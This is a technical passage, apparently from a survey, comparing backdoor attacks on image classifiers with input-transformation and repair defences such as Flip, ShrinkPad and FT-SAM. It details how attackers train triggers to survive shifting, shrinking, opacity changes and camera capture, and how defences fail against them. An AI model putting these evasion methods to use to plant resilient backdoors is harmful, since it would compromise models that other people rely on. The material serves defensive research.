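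FT-SAM can also fail. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it cut the ASR of BadNets from 91.0% to 2.2% but left that of AdvDoor, which uses an adversarial perturbation as its trigger, at 98.9%, though on CIFAR-10 it had cut AdvDoor's ASR to 1.2%. A defender cannot easily notice such a failure, because the repaired model's clean accuracy looks fine in both cases and measuring the ASR requires the trigger.

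An attacker can also prepare a model to survive repair, as Xu and colleagues did with an attack called Grond. After every pass of training, Grond finds channels that react too strongly and replaces their weights with the layer's average, so that the backdoor spreads over many neurons instead of a few. With 5% of the data poisoned, Grond's ASR was still 80.1% after FT-SAM and averaged 93.4% over five fine-tuning repairs.

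Grond's trigger is a faint perturbation over the whole picture, similar to the one that Flip handled well in the tests by Li and colleagues. Flip might therefore work where the repairs fail, but Xu and colleagues did not include flipping or shrinking among the 17 defences they tested.

### Choosing between them

A customer who can only send pictures to an online service can't repair the model. If their pictures look much the same in a mirror, they can use Flip at no cost. Otherwise they can use ShrinkPad, which also costs nothing but lowers accuracy. Comparing each picture's labels before and after the change doubles the number of queries, which may double the bill.

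Someone who holds the weights, has a few hundred clean pictures and expects heavy use should normally repair the model first, with FT-SAM or a similar method. The repair takes trivial time compared with months of queries, and it is likely to reduce accuracy less than ShrinkPad does. Flip is still worth adding afterwards where the pictures allow it, because it lowers accuracy by less than a point and fails for different reasons than repair does. It can also protect the model while the repair runs.

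Changing inputs makes more sense when a model is replaced often. A company that receives a new version from its supplier every week would have to repair and test each one, and a version that classifies 10,000 pictures before it is replaced falls far short of the break-even point. Flip needs no tuning and can be applied unchanged to each new version.

ZIP and TeCo take more than a second per picture, which is acceptable for a few hundred suspicious files but too slow for a live service. Neural Cleanse is hard to justify for repair alone, but if an investigator wants evidence that a supplier planted a backdoor, the trigger it reconstructs can be worth a night of computing.

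## Attacks trained to tolerate a moved trigger

Flip and ShrinkPad work because the model learned the trigger in only one place. An attacker who expects these defences can move the trigger during training. Li and colleagues published this attack alongside the defences. They randomly flip, shrink and pad each poisoned image before the network trains on it, so the network learns the trigger in many positions. They mark attacks trained this way with a plus sign, as in BadNets+. Later papers tested the attack against other defences, often under the name PhysicalBA.

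### An average over transformations

An ordinary backdoor attack looks for the weights w that minimise the average error L over the clean and poisoned images. The transformation-trained version minimises

E_θ [ E_(x,y) L( C(x; w), y ) ]

Here θ stands for the transformation's settings, which determine whether the picture is mirrored, how much it is shrunk and where it is placed. For each θ, the inner average covers the clean pictures and the poisoned pictures transformed with those settings. The outer average covers every θ the attacker allows.

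The attacker usually doesn't know which settings the defender will use, so they choose a limit for each transformation. Li and colleagues used a random flip followed by a random ShrinkPad of up to 4 pixels. If the image can shrink by any whole number of pixels from 0 to 4, there are 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 55 combinations of size and position, and flipping doubles this to 110 versions of each poisoned image.

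Training on every version of each poisoned image would take too much computation, so Li and colleagues drew one version at random each time the image came up. They trained VGG-19 for 164 passes over the data, so the network still learned from many versions of each image.

After Flip and ShrinkPad, a patch from the bottom right corner is always within four pixels of that corner or, if mirrored, of the bottom left one. The network therefore only has to recognise the patch in those positions.

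The table shows the ASR of the three transformation-trained attacks on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the result for VGG-19, then ResNet-34, as percentages.

| Attack | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad-2 | ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets+ | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Blended+ | 99.9 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 98.7 / 99.5 |
| Label-consistent+ | 86.0 / 96.4 | 86.3 / 97.3 | 97.2 / 97.4 | 90.9 / 98.7 |

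Under Flip and ShrinkPad-4, ordinary BadNets fell to between 0.8% and 1.6%, while BadNets+ stayed at 100%.

A high ASR under ShrinkPad could also come from the black border that ShrinkPad adds. If only the poisoned images had gone through ShrinkPad in training, the network could have learned to label any picture with a black border "deer". ShrinkPad would then add this second trigger to every picture, and the attack would succeed even if the network no longer recognised the patch. Routine cropping also puts black edges on clean training pictures, but never on two opposite sides of the same picture. ShrinkPad-4 puts them on two opposite sides in 84% of its placements.

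To rule out this explanation, Li and colleagues applied the same random transformations to the clean training pictures, so that a black border no longer helped predict the label. The attacker in these tests therefore controlled the whole training process, because someone who only contributes poisoned images can't transform the clean ones.

### The contest over shrinking size

Li and colleagues then tried different ShrinkPad settings against models trained for up to 4 pixels of shrinking. The attack success rate stayed very high for settings up to 4 pixels and fell sharply beyond that. They conclude that a defender should shrink pictures by more than the attacker trained for.

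With s = 8, for example, the patch has nine possible offsets in each direction, and five of them leave it within four pixels of its corner. Both offsets fall in that range in 25 of the 81 placements, or 31%. The patch is also a quarter smaller, compared with at most an eighth in training, which may disable it even in those placements. If the shrinking doesn't disable it, an attacker who submits the same picture five times has an 84% chance of getting at least one of those placements.

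The defender doesn't know the attacker's limit, and shrinking further lowers accuracy. At s = 8, a CIFAR-10 picture keeps 56% of its pixels. ShrinkPad had already lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points in the main CIFAR-10 test by Chen, Shao and colleagues.

The attacker loses much less by raising the limit. When Li and colleagues trained BadNets+ and Blended+ with larger limits, the ASR without a defence hardly changed, and under ShrinkPad-4 it stayed at about 100%. An attacker who controls the training can therefore prepare for more shrinking than a defender is likely to use. The same applies to other transformations. A defender can use only those that leave ordinary pictures recognisable, and the attacker can identify these by testing the model before handing it over.

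Training an attack to tolerate movement does make it less successful when poisoned images are scarce. The label-consistent attack poisoned 1,250 images, a tenth as many as BadNets. Training it this way lowered its ASR on VGG-19 from 95.6% to 86.0% with no defence, and larger limits lowered it further. Li and colleagues explain that a more varied trigger takes more poisoned images to learn. With 110 versions, each version appears on average about 114 times per pass if there are 12,500 poisoned images, but only about 11 times if there are 1,250.

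ShrinkPad made this attack stronger, raising the ASR on VGG-19 from 86.0% without a defence to 97.2% with ShrinkPad-2. One possible reason is that most poisoned images were shrunk in training, so the model learned to recognise a trigger shrunk by two pixels better than one at its original size. The ResNet-34 results fit this explanation less well, because the ASR was highest with ShrinkPad-4, the largest shrinkage in the range.

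### Triggers in front of a camera

A trigger's appearance on camera changes with distance, angle and light, even if nobody is defending the model. Li and colleagues argue that random transformations in training approximate these changes, so an attack that survives ShrinkPad should also work on photographs.

To check this, they printed some CIFAR-10 pictures with the trigger and photographed them from near and far. They also photographed pictures with the trigger that were unlike anything in the training set. The BadNets+ model labelled every photograph "deer", while the ordinary BadNets model gave the true labels. They tested only a few pictures and report no success rate, so this shows that the attack can work through a camera but not how often it does.

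Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, ran a much larger test with real objects as triggers. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects: sunglasses, a bandana, dot stickers, white tape, two temporary tattoos and clip-on earrings. They then trained face recognition networks on a mix of clean and poisoned photographs. When 25% were poisoned, six of the seven triggers had an ASR of at least 98% on VGG16.

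In Wenger and colleagues' study, the attacker could add photographs but didn't control the training. The backdoors tolerated movement because the photographs were varied and because ordinary data augmentation flipped and rotated all the training pictures and shifted them by up to 10% of their width and height, or 22 pixels on a 224-pixel picture. ShrinkPad-28, the equivalent of ShrinkPad-4 at this size, would move a trigger in the centre by at most 14 pixels. Wenger and colleagues did not test Flip or ShrinkPad, but neither seems likely to stop these backdoors.

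The exception was the earrings, which had an ASR of 69% and reduced clean accuracy from 100% to 92%. Wenger and colleagues traced this to the earrings' position at the edge of the face. When they edited the earrings onto the middle of the face and trained new models, the ASR was 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered the sunglasses' ASR from 99% to 81%.

This differs from the effect Flip exploits, because the trigger was in the same area in training and in use. The models responded little to anything outside the face. They started from networks already trained to recognise faces, and Wenger and colleagues retrained only the last two layers, which probably limited their ability to learn a trigger elsewhere.

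An attacker may not need photographs of the real object to poison the training set. Models trained on pictures with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas also responded to people wearing real ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues had earlier needed such photographs to make real glasses work as a trigger, so whether digital editing is enough may depend on the object and on how realistic the editing is.

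The physical triggers were also hard to detect. With its threshold set to flag 5% of clean pictures, STRIP caught 11% to 41% of triggered ones, depending on the object. A real object, unlike a high-contrast patch, fades when STRIP blends another photograph over it.

These tests were still fairly easy for the attacker, because their photographs came from the same collection as the poisoned ones. Xue, He and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* that people in such photographs face the camera at a suitable distance. They compared this simple setting with a complex one in which angle, distance and lighting varied.

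On each pass of training, their method has a 50% chance of changing each poisoned photograph. The changes are scaling by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2, tilting by up to 90 degrees, rotation, brightness shifts and random noise. They tested it on a face recognition network with 100 people, using objects stuck to or worn on the attacker's face as triggers. The table gives the average ASR without and with these changes in training.

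| Trigger | Simple setting | Complex setting |
|---|---|---|
| Black square on the forehead | 91% / 99% | 5% / 78% |
| Black triangle | 96% / 97% | 11% / 82% |
| Black-framed glasses | 96% / 100% | 9% / 79% |
| Black square on the chin | 87% / 97% | 10% / 75% |

Each average comes from only five runs of 20 photographs, but the differences in the complex setting are far too large to be due to chance. Adding more poisoned images did not work as well as varying them. With 50 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the training set, the square had an ASR of 15% in the complex setting without the changes and 90% with them.

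Xue and colleagues describe an attacker who only poisons data, but changing the images at every training pass requires control of training. An attacker without that control could submit several altered copies of each photograph. Xue and colleagues applied all five changes together, so their results don't show how much the changes in position and size contributed.

Researchers have been slower to test moved triggers in object detectors. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) found in *BadDet+* that earlier attacks on detectors had been tested with only one trigger position, and that several also assumed a fixed trigger size. One of these attacks makes objects vanish from the detector's output. On a large set of everyday scenes, its ASR was 32–38% across three detectors when the trigger's size varied with the object. Training it with triggers of random sizes raised this to 55–80%.

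Dunnett and colleagues' own attack reached at least 97% by adding a penalty to the training objective whenever the detector confidently gave a triggered object its true label. They report that it tolerates changes in position and size and carries over better to real traffic signs, but it also requires control of the training.

### Changing the trigger's strength

A trigger can also vary in appearance while staying in place. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (USENIX Security 2025), Lin, Zhao and colleagues trained models with triggers of one opacity and tested them with another. The table shows the ASR for a square patch on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training set poisoned.

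| Opacity in training | Used at 0.2 | Used at 0.4 | Used at 0.6 | Used at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.3% | 19.5% | 22.9% | 25.9% |
| 0.3 | 89.0% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 11.1% | 91.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 9.9% | 15.7% | 84.4% | 100% |

An ASR of about 10% here means the backdoor has no effect, because the test pictures evidently include those already in the target class.

A backdoor learned from a faint trigger also responds to a stronger one, but a backdoor learned from a strong trigger often doesn't respond to a fainter one. This agrees with the brightness experiment by Li and colleagues. However, if the trigger is too faint in training, as at 0.2, the network hardly learns it. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) found that a trigger can also be too strong in training. With a corner patch of 2 by 2 pixels, the ASR on CIFAR-10 rose with the trigger's strength in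 training up to a point and then declined.

An attacker can combine the advantages of strong and faint triggers by using both in training. Lin and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training set and compared models by worst-case ASR, the lowest ASR across a range of trigger opacities at test time. The best model trained with a single opacity had a worst-case ASR of 10.61%, so at some opacity its backdoor didn't work at all. Using an opacity of 0.7 for half the poisoned images and 0.1 for the other half raised the worst-case ASR to 92.77%. The paper's abstract gives the mixture behind this result as 1.0 and 0.1, but the results table lists only 66.98% for that mixture.

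Changing the trigger after training can also help the attacker avoid detection. SCALE-UP, which flags pictures whose predicted label stays the same when their pixel values are multiplied, had an AUROC of 0.96 when the trigger was fully opaque in both training and use. Lin and colleagues found that lowering the opacity to 0.7 after training reduced the AUROC to 0.62, but reduced the ASR only from 99.65% to 91.62%. This fits the earlier example in which scaling erased a faint trigger.

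Making the trigger fainter in training instead makes the poisoned images harder to detect during dataset cleaning. Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers among a network's internal features, found 98.6% of the poisoned images when the trigger's opacity was 0.9, but 12.8% when it was 0.4. The attack trained at 0.4 opacity still succeeded 96.5% of the time when the trigger was fully opaque at test time.

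Lin and colleagues also varied the trigger's size and found that a larger trigger was not always more effective. They trained a model on face pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, using a bomb-shaped patch 8 pixels wide as the trigger. The ASR was 99.8% with the patch at that width but 34.1% with it enlarged to 24 pixels, close to the roughly 28% they measured when a backdoor had no effect. They attribute such failures to the small overlap between the large patch and the small one. Enlarging a patch moves most of its parts, so trigger alignment can fail even though the patch is easier to see. The effect depends on the pattern. A patch showing a cartoon character still worked 99.6% of the time after the same enlargement.

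Shrinking the trigger slightly barely weakened the attack. A model trained with the bomb at 24 pixels had an ASR of 99.3% when the patch was 20 pixels wide and 63.1% when it was 16. ShrinkPad-4 shrinks each side of a CIFAR-10 picture by only an eighth, so its effect probably comes more from moving and blurring the trigger than from making it smaller.

None of these attacks trained the model on a moved trigger. Training with mixed opacities may help a backdoor survive the blurring in ShrinkPad, but Flip would still put a corner patch on the wrong side. Lin and colleagues tested neither defence. An attacker who controls the training could vary the trigger's position and opacity together.

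### Triggers that never appeared in training

All the attacks above either train the model on some of the variation it will face or use the same trigger at a different strength. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, July 2026) poisons the training set with a single trigger and later uses a family of different ones. The attacker can alter a small share of the training data but doesn't know the victim's network or training method, and prepares the triggers on a substitute network trained on separate data.

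The attack has two stages:

1. Find a training trigger that gives different pictures similar internal features in the substitute network, well inside the region where it outputs the target label.
2. Generate variants of that trigger and keep those that produce nearly the same features, even if the variants themselves look different.

The reason this can work is fairly simple. Suppose the target label leads every other label by γ at the centre of the features produced by the training trigger. Suppose also that moving one unit away from that centre changes any label's score by at most L. If a variant moves a picture's features a distance ρ from the centre, the target label's score falls by at most Lρ and a rival's rises by at most Lρ. The model therefore keeps the target label as long as

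2Lρ < γ

This compares features rather than pixels, so a variant that looks quite different from the original trigger can still work. Feng and colleagues don't estimate L for their networks, so the inequality explains the design but doesn't predict the ASR.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 1% of the training set poisoned, the training trigger had an ASR of 99.5%, and the unseen family averaged 97.1%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. Random variants from the same restricted set of patterns averaged 75.0%, and keeping only those with similar features raised this to 93.5%. Patterns from outside the set scored 10.1%, about chance for ten classes, so the backdoor responds to many triggers but not to arbitrary ones.

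Feng and colleagues report that the attack success rate also stayed high when they flipped or resized the triggered images. They take this as evidence that the backdoor doesn't depend on exact pixels. Routine flipping during the victim's training could have the same effect, because the network would then also learn the mirrored trigger. Testing a victim model trained without flips would separate the two explanations.

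## Triggers that have no single place in the image

An attacker can also avoid relying on one position by using a trigger that affects the whole picture, such as a faint overlay, a slight warp or a rotation. Such a trigger has no learned position for ShrinkPad to move it away from. But shrinking blurs the picture, so a trigger made of fine detail may still fail.

### A picture blended over the image

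In the Blended attack that Chen, Shao and colleagues tested, the trigger is a Hello Kitty cartoon at 0.1 opacity, which changes each pixel by at most about 25 of 255 brightness levels. ShrinkPad-4 moves each part of the cartoon by no more than four pixels. The effect of this shift depends on how quickly the pattern changes from one pixel to the next.

Any pattern is a sum of waves of different lengths. If a filter matches one of these waves, shifting the wave by δ pixels multiplies the filter's response by

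cos(2πδ/λ)

where λ is the wavelength in pixels. After a shift of two pixels, the filter keeps 92% of its response to a wave 32 pixels long, the full width of a CIFAR-10 picture. It keeps 71% at a wavelength of 16 pixels and nothing at 8. At 4 pixels, the response changes sign. Large shapes therefore survive a small shift, while fine lines don't.

Two of the attacks tested by Miah and Bi use triggers that have no single place in the image. LF uses a smooth, low-frequency trigger, and on CIFAR-10 its attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 99.7% to 96.8% under ShrinkPad. SIG covers the picture with faint stripes, and its ASR fell from 99.9% to 0.1%. If the stripes repeat six times across the picture, their wavelength is 5.3 pixels, short enough for a two-pixel shift to reverse most of the response.

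A cartoon contains both large shapes and fine outlines, so the formula alone doesn't predict how well Blended will work. Photographs already vary a lot at large scales, for example where a bright sky meets dark ground. A faint large shape is hard to tell apart from this variation, so the network may rely more on the outlines, which ShrinkPad disrupts. Flip may be less effective, since Hello Kitty's face is nearly symmetrical.

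### WaNet: a smooth warp

WaNet, an attack by Nguyen and Tran, adds no pattern at all. It bends the picture slightly, as if someone had printed it on rubber and stretched it. A displacement field M gives the direction and distance for each point u:

x'(u) = x(u + M(u))

The attacker chooses random displacements on a coarse grid and interpolates between them, so neighbouring pixels move almost together.

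ShrinkPad leaves this warp largely intact. Let r = 1 − s/W be the factor by which it shrinks the picture, and d the random offset, so that a point at u lands at q = ru + d. The result is the same as shrinking the clean picture first and then warping it with the field

M'(q) = r · M((q − d)/r)

With s = 4 on a CIFAR-10 image, r is 0.875, so the warp becomes one eighth weaker. It also shifts by up to four pixels. The original displacements on a 4 by 4 grid are about ten pixels apart, so a shift of one or two pixels changes the field only moderately. WaNet should therefore survive ShrinkPad better than a corner patch.

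ShrinkPad should weaken the attack somewhat, for two reasons. The classifier never sees the unwarped picture, so it has to recognise the warp from traces such as bent edges and uneven blur, and ShrinkPad adds more blur. Nguyen and Tran also train the network on other random warps with correct labels, which teaches it to respond only to one particular warping field. Flip should disrupt that field more than ShrinkPad does, because it reverses the horizontal displacements and moves them to the other side of the image.

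### ISSBA: a different pattern for each image

ISSBA computes a separate, nearly invisible pattern for every picture:

x' = x + t(x)

*3S-Attack* (2025), a paper on another hard-to-see trigger, describes how ISSBA trains an encoder and a decoder originally designed to hide messages in pictures (steganography). The encoder hides a string chosen by the attacker, and the decoder learns to read it back. In tests reported in *BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022), ISSBA had an ASR of 99.99% on CIFAR-10 with no defence. Clean accuracy was 88.3%, four points below that of a model without a backdoor.

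ISSBA's patterns differ between pictures, so the classifier can't learn one arrangement of pixels in one place. It has to learn something the patterns share, perhaps a faint texture. Moving such a texture should have little effect, but resampling could erase it, since shrinking removes over half the variance in a picture's finest detail. ShrinkPad might therefore work against ISSBA for a different reason than against BadNets. The recent ShrinkPad comparisons by Chen, Shao, Miah, Ahlers and their respective colleagues don't test this, because they don't include ISSBA.

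The closest attack Ahlers and colleagues do include is InputAware, which also generates a trigger for each picture. They found that with ShrinkPad, a CIFAR-10 model gave the true label to 62.4% of pictures with InputAware triggers, slightly below the 67.4% for BadNets.

### BATT: a rotation as the trigger

BATT uses a spatial transformation as its trigger, the same kind of operation that the defender applies to inputs. Xu, Li and colleagues rotated 5% of the training pictures anticlockwise by 16 degrees and gave them the target label. They rotated the remaining pictures by random angles of up to 10 degrees in either direction and kept their labels, so that not every rotation would activate the backdoor. A second version shifts the picture six pixels to the right instead. With no defence, both versions had an attack success rate above 99.6% on CIFAR-10.

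ShrinkPad should have no effect on the rotation version, because a ship tilted by 16 degrees is still tilted by 16 degrees after the picture is shrunk evenly and moved. Flip should work better, because it turns an anticlockwise tilt into a clockwise one, which the network hasn't learned to associate with the target label. But if the victim's training pipeline flips pictures at random, the network learns both tilts and Flip no longer helps.

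Rotating every input at random is risky for the defender because it would move some triggered images away from the angle that activates the backdoor but also move some clean ones onto it. Xu, Li and colleagues found that angles close to 16 degrees could also activate the backdoor, so a tilted camera might trigger it by accident.

Rotation also worked as a trigger in photographs of real traffic signs. The researchers took the photographs with a phone held at different angles. The model labeled every photograph taken at the chosen angle as a 30 speed limit, the target label, and labeled the others correctly. Digital rotation can leave black corners, but a photograph taken at an angle has none, so the model must have learned the tilt itself.

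BATT requires the attacker to replace the clean training images as well as the poisoned ones, which someone who can only add a few images to a dataset can't do. Once in place, the backdoor is hard to remove. On German road signs, 30 passes of fine-tuning hardly lowered the ASR, and a repair method called neural attention distillation left it at 99.99%, although the same method cut BadNets' ASR to 0.21%.

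### What the scores show

The table shows ShrinkPad's results on ResNet-18 from tests by Chen, Shao and colleagues. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent. PhysicalBA is the attack trained on transformed triggers. Adaptive-Patch adds some triggered pictures with correct labels to make the poisoned ones harder to detect.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad | ImageNet subset, no defence | ImageNet subset, ShrinkPad |
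|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.24 / 100 | 84.51 / 13.37 | 65.42 / 99.55 | 61.44 / 2.65 |
| Blended | 91.04 / 100 | 83.95 / 5.94 | 66.15 / 98.93 | 59.84 / 24.53 |
| WaNet | 91.15 / 99.97 | 84.45 / 34.79 | 67.11 / 98.81 | 59.44 / 40.12 |
| BATT | 92.48 / 100 | 86.13 / 100 | 67.76 / 100 | 70.40 / 100 |
| PhysicalBA | 93.77 / 99.99 | 90.07 / 13.67 | 71.64 / 99.80 | 71.80 / 56.73 |
| Label-consistent | 92.12 / 95.95 | 85.87 / 9.61 | 67.44 / 80.96 | 61.48 / 0.86 |
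| Adaptive-Patch | 91.34 / 97.17 | 84.42 / 9.34 | 66.76 / 93.20 | 62.44 / 6.37 |

As expected, ShrinkPad has no effect on BATT, and WaNet survives better than BadNets on both datasets. The result for Blended is less clear. Its trigger fills the frame, but it survives less well than BadNets on CIFAR-10, so filling the frame is not enough to protect a trigger.

Blur may explain why the Blended attack did better on the larger pictures. Resampling mixes neighbouring pixels, which blurs a cartoon's outline more in a picture 32 pixels across than in one 224 pixels across. Blur would still damage the larger BadNets patch if the patch's pattern changes at every pixel. This is a conjecture, because the experiment didn't separate the effects of blur from those of movement.

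ShrinkPad also appears to reduce accuracy less on models that the attacker trained on moved pictures. On the ImageNet subset, it slightly raised accuracy for PhysicalBA and BATT but lowered it by 4.0 to 7.7 points for the other attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3.7 points for PhysicalBA and by 6.3 to 7.1 for the rest, including BATT. A defender who checks only clean accuracy may therefore rate ShrinkPad highest on a model that it does little to protect.

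*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ShrinkPad on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.3%, averaged over four attacks.

| Attack on the vision transformer | ASR, no defence | ASR, ShrinkPad |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.3% | 14.4% |
| WaNet | 84.7% | 51.3% |
| BATT | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| PhysicalBA | 89.4% | 88.3% |

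These figures may start from a floor of about 10%. A model with no backdoor had an "ASR" of 10.1% for BadNets, although its clean accuracy was 98.8%. Li, Arora and colleagues say they took triggered pictures only from outside the target class, so this model should have scored close to zero, and it is unclear why it didn't. If target-class pictures made up a tenth of the test and always counted as successes, the ASR without them would be (A − 10)/90, where A is the reported percentage. BadNets would then fall to about 5% and WaNet to 46%. WaNet survives much better than BadNets with or without this correction.

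### How often the correct label returns

A stricter measure than the ASR is the share of triggered pictures that receive their true label:

P = Pr[ C(T(S(x))) = y | y ≠ target ]

If a classifier labels 5 of 100 triggered ship images as "deer" (the target label), 60 as "ship" and 35 as "truck", the ASR is 5% but P is only 60%. P can't exceed one minus the ASR, because an image that receives its true label can't also receive the target label.

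In Miah and Bi's test of SIG, ShrinkPad reduced the ASR to 0.1%, but only 36.1% of triggered pictures received their true label. Almost 64% received a wrong label other than the target. If the errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the target class would have received about 7% of the pictures. The figure may be much lower because the model had stopped recognising the target class without the stripes. With no defence, its clean accuracy was 86.6%, compared with about 94.5% for most other attacks, a gap nearly as large as losing one of the ten classes would produce.

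Ahlers and colleagues measured P under ShrinkPad for seven attacks. FTrojan adds a fixed change to two frequency bands, BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels, and Blind plants its backdoor by changing how the training code calculates errors. Each cell below gives P with ShrinkPad, followed by clean accuracy without it, as percentages.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 18 layers | CIFAR-10, 34 layers | German road signs, 18 layers |
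|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 67.4 / 91.9 | 64.2 / 92.5 | 27.1 / 96.1 |
| Blended | 33.8 / 93.6 | 37.6 / 94.0 | 4.1 / 97.1 |
| WaNet | 65.6 / 91.2 | 49.7 / 90.2 | 41.7 / 96.8 |
| InputAware | 62.4 / 91.3 | 59.4 / 91.6 | 58.5 / 97.5 |
| BppAttack | 75.9 / 91.1 | 65.5 / 92.2 | 28.2 / 96.8 |
| FTrojan | 78.9 / 93.6 | 78.1 / 93.6 | 91.7 / 98.1 |
| Blind | 26.9 / 80.2 | 48.6 / 89.4 | 33.7 / 57.3 |

Blended had the lowest ASR of the seven attacks that Chen, Shao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, but in Ahlers and colleagues' tests the true label returned for only about a third of pictures. The backdoor may have survived more often in those tests, where the attack settings may have been different, but Ahlers and colleagues don't report the ASR under ShrinkPad.

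A cartoon overlay could still cause errors after the backdoor has failed. Unlike a corner patch, it covers the whole object even after it is moved. Every training image with this overlay had the target label, so nothing in training taught the network to recognise the objects underneath.

FTrojan shows that a trigger can affect the whole picture and still be easy to defeat. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that ShrinkPad works where a trigger is very sensitive to resizing. The 91.7% result on road signs shows that shrinking doesn't by itself make the signs unrecognisable. So unless the BadNets and Blended models tolerate shrinking far less well, their much lower results on the same dataset must come mostly from their triggers.

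The table compares P with undefended clean accuracy, which is slightly unfair to ShrinkPad because ShrinkPad also causes errors on clean pictures. Clean accuracy with ShrinkPad switched on is a better reference. In Miah and Bi's tests of BadNets on CIFAR-10, that accuracy was 69.9% and P was 38.6%, so the trigger still lowered accuracy by 31 points.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, Miah and Bi report an attack success rate of 100% for BppAttack under ShrinkPad. The model classified only 7.0% of clean pictures correctly, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. ShrinkPad may have pushed nearly every picture towards the target label, whether or not it carried a trigger. A defender can check for this by counting, for each label, how often transformed clean pictures from other classes receive it.

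### Why the results for PhysicalBA disagree

Under ShrinkPad, PhysicalBA had ASRs of 13.67% and 56.73% in tests by Chen, Shao and colleagues, but 88.3% in tests by Li, Arora and colleagues, almost the same as the 89.4% measured without a defence. PhysicalBA trains the model to tolerate a moved trigger, so the 88.3% is expected, but it is surprising that the 13.67% is practically the same as the ASR for ordinary BadNets.

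| | Chen, Shao and colleagues | Li, Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer, 12 layers |
| Training set poisoned | 10% | 5% |
| Attack software | BackdoorBox | BackdoorBox |
| ShrinkPad setting | Open-source code, size not given | Toolbox default |
| PhysicalBA on CIFAR-10, before and after | 99.99%, 13.67% | 89.4%, 88.3% |
| BadNets on CIFAR-10, before and after | 100%, 13.37% | 96.3%, 14.4% |

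A weak or faulty ShrinkPad can't explain the 88.3%, because the same defence nearly stopped BadNets on the transformer. The share of poisoned images doesn't explain it either, since more poisoning should have made the attack on ResNet-18 stronger. Even if target-class pictures inflated the transformer's score, correcting for them would lower it only to 87%.

Padding size is a more likely explanation. In the original experiments, attacks trained with transformations survived shrinking up to the amount used in training and failed soon beyond it. If Chen, Shao and colleagues shrank their CIFAR-10 pictures by more than that, PhysicalBA would fail in their tests. Heavier shrinking also fits their loss of clean accuracy, which on most attacks was about twice the original average. The two groups could have used different amounts because BackdoorBox's size setting is ambiguous.

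This still doesn't explain PhysicalBA's 56.73% ASR on the ImageNet subset. Shrinking the images less relative to their size would let PhysicalBA survive, but it should also have helped BadNets, whose ASR was only 2.65%. Running both models at every padding size and recording the range of transformations used in training would show how much of the disagreement comes from the settings.

### Moved triggers in vision transformers

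The type of model may also matter. In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained each of several networks with a trigger at one position in the image, then tested the trigger everywhere else. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a 3 by 3 patch worked only at the exact position used in training, and the average ASR over all 900 positions was around 10%.

They repeated the test on a vision transformer that divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 196 tiles. The trigger filled exactly one tile. When they trained it in the central tile, an opaque version had an average ASR of 99.3% over all tiles, and a faint version had 79.8%. Making the faint trigger stronger raised its average to as much as 98.9%. When they trained the faint trigger in the top left tile instead, it worked well only in the top row and left column.

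Liu, Qiao and colleagues attribute this to self-attention, which lets a transformer relate distant tiles to one another. A transformer also processes the contents of every tile with the same weights, so moving a trigger by exactly one tile produces the same contents in a new place.

ShrinkPad usually blurs a tile-sized trigger and spreads it over several neighbouring tiles, because it doesn't move pictures in whole tiles. This may be why it still worked against BadNets on the transformer. Flip is more worrying for the defender. With 14 equal columns of tiles, it moves each column exactly onto another and only reverses the pattern inside the tiles. A symmetrical trigger would stay intact, and if the attacker had trained it near the centre, it would probably still work.

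However, moving the trigger does weaken some backdoors in transformers. In a later comparison by Liu, Qiao and colleagues, an ordinary BadNets patch the size of one tile averaged an ASR of 14.3% over all positions on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their own attack, PASTA, reached 98.9% by training a faint trigger at nine positions, but it requires the attacker to control the training.

A defender with access to the weights can stop attacks that survive ShrinkPad by combining models. Li, Arora and colleagues build a new transformer from some components of one model and the remaining components of another. Two backdoored models rarely store their backdoors in the same components, so the combination tends to break both. Combining a BATT model with a PhysicalBA model reduced the two ASRs to 9.8% and 10.0%, about the level of a model with no backdoor, with a clean accuracy of 98.8%. The defender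 needs two models of the same design for related tasks and 20 to 50 clean pictures per class. Finding which components to swap took 2.6 hours, but this is necessary only once for each model design.
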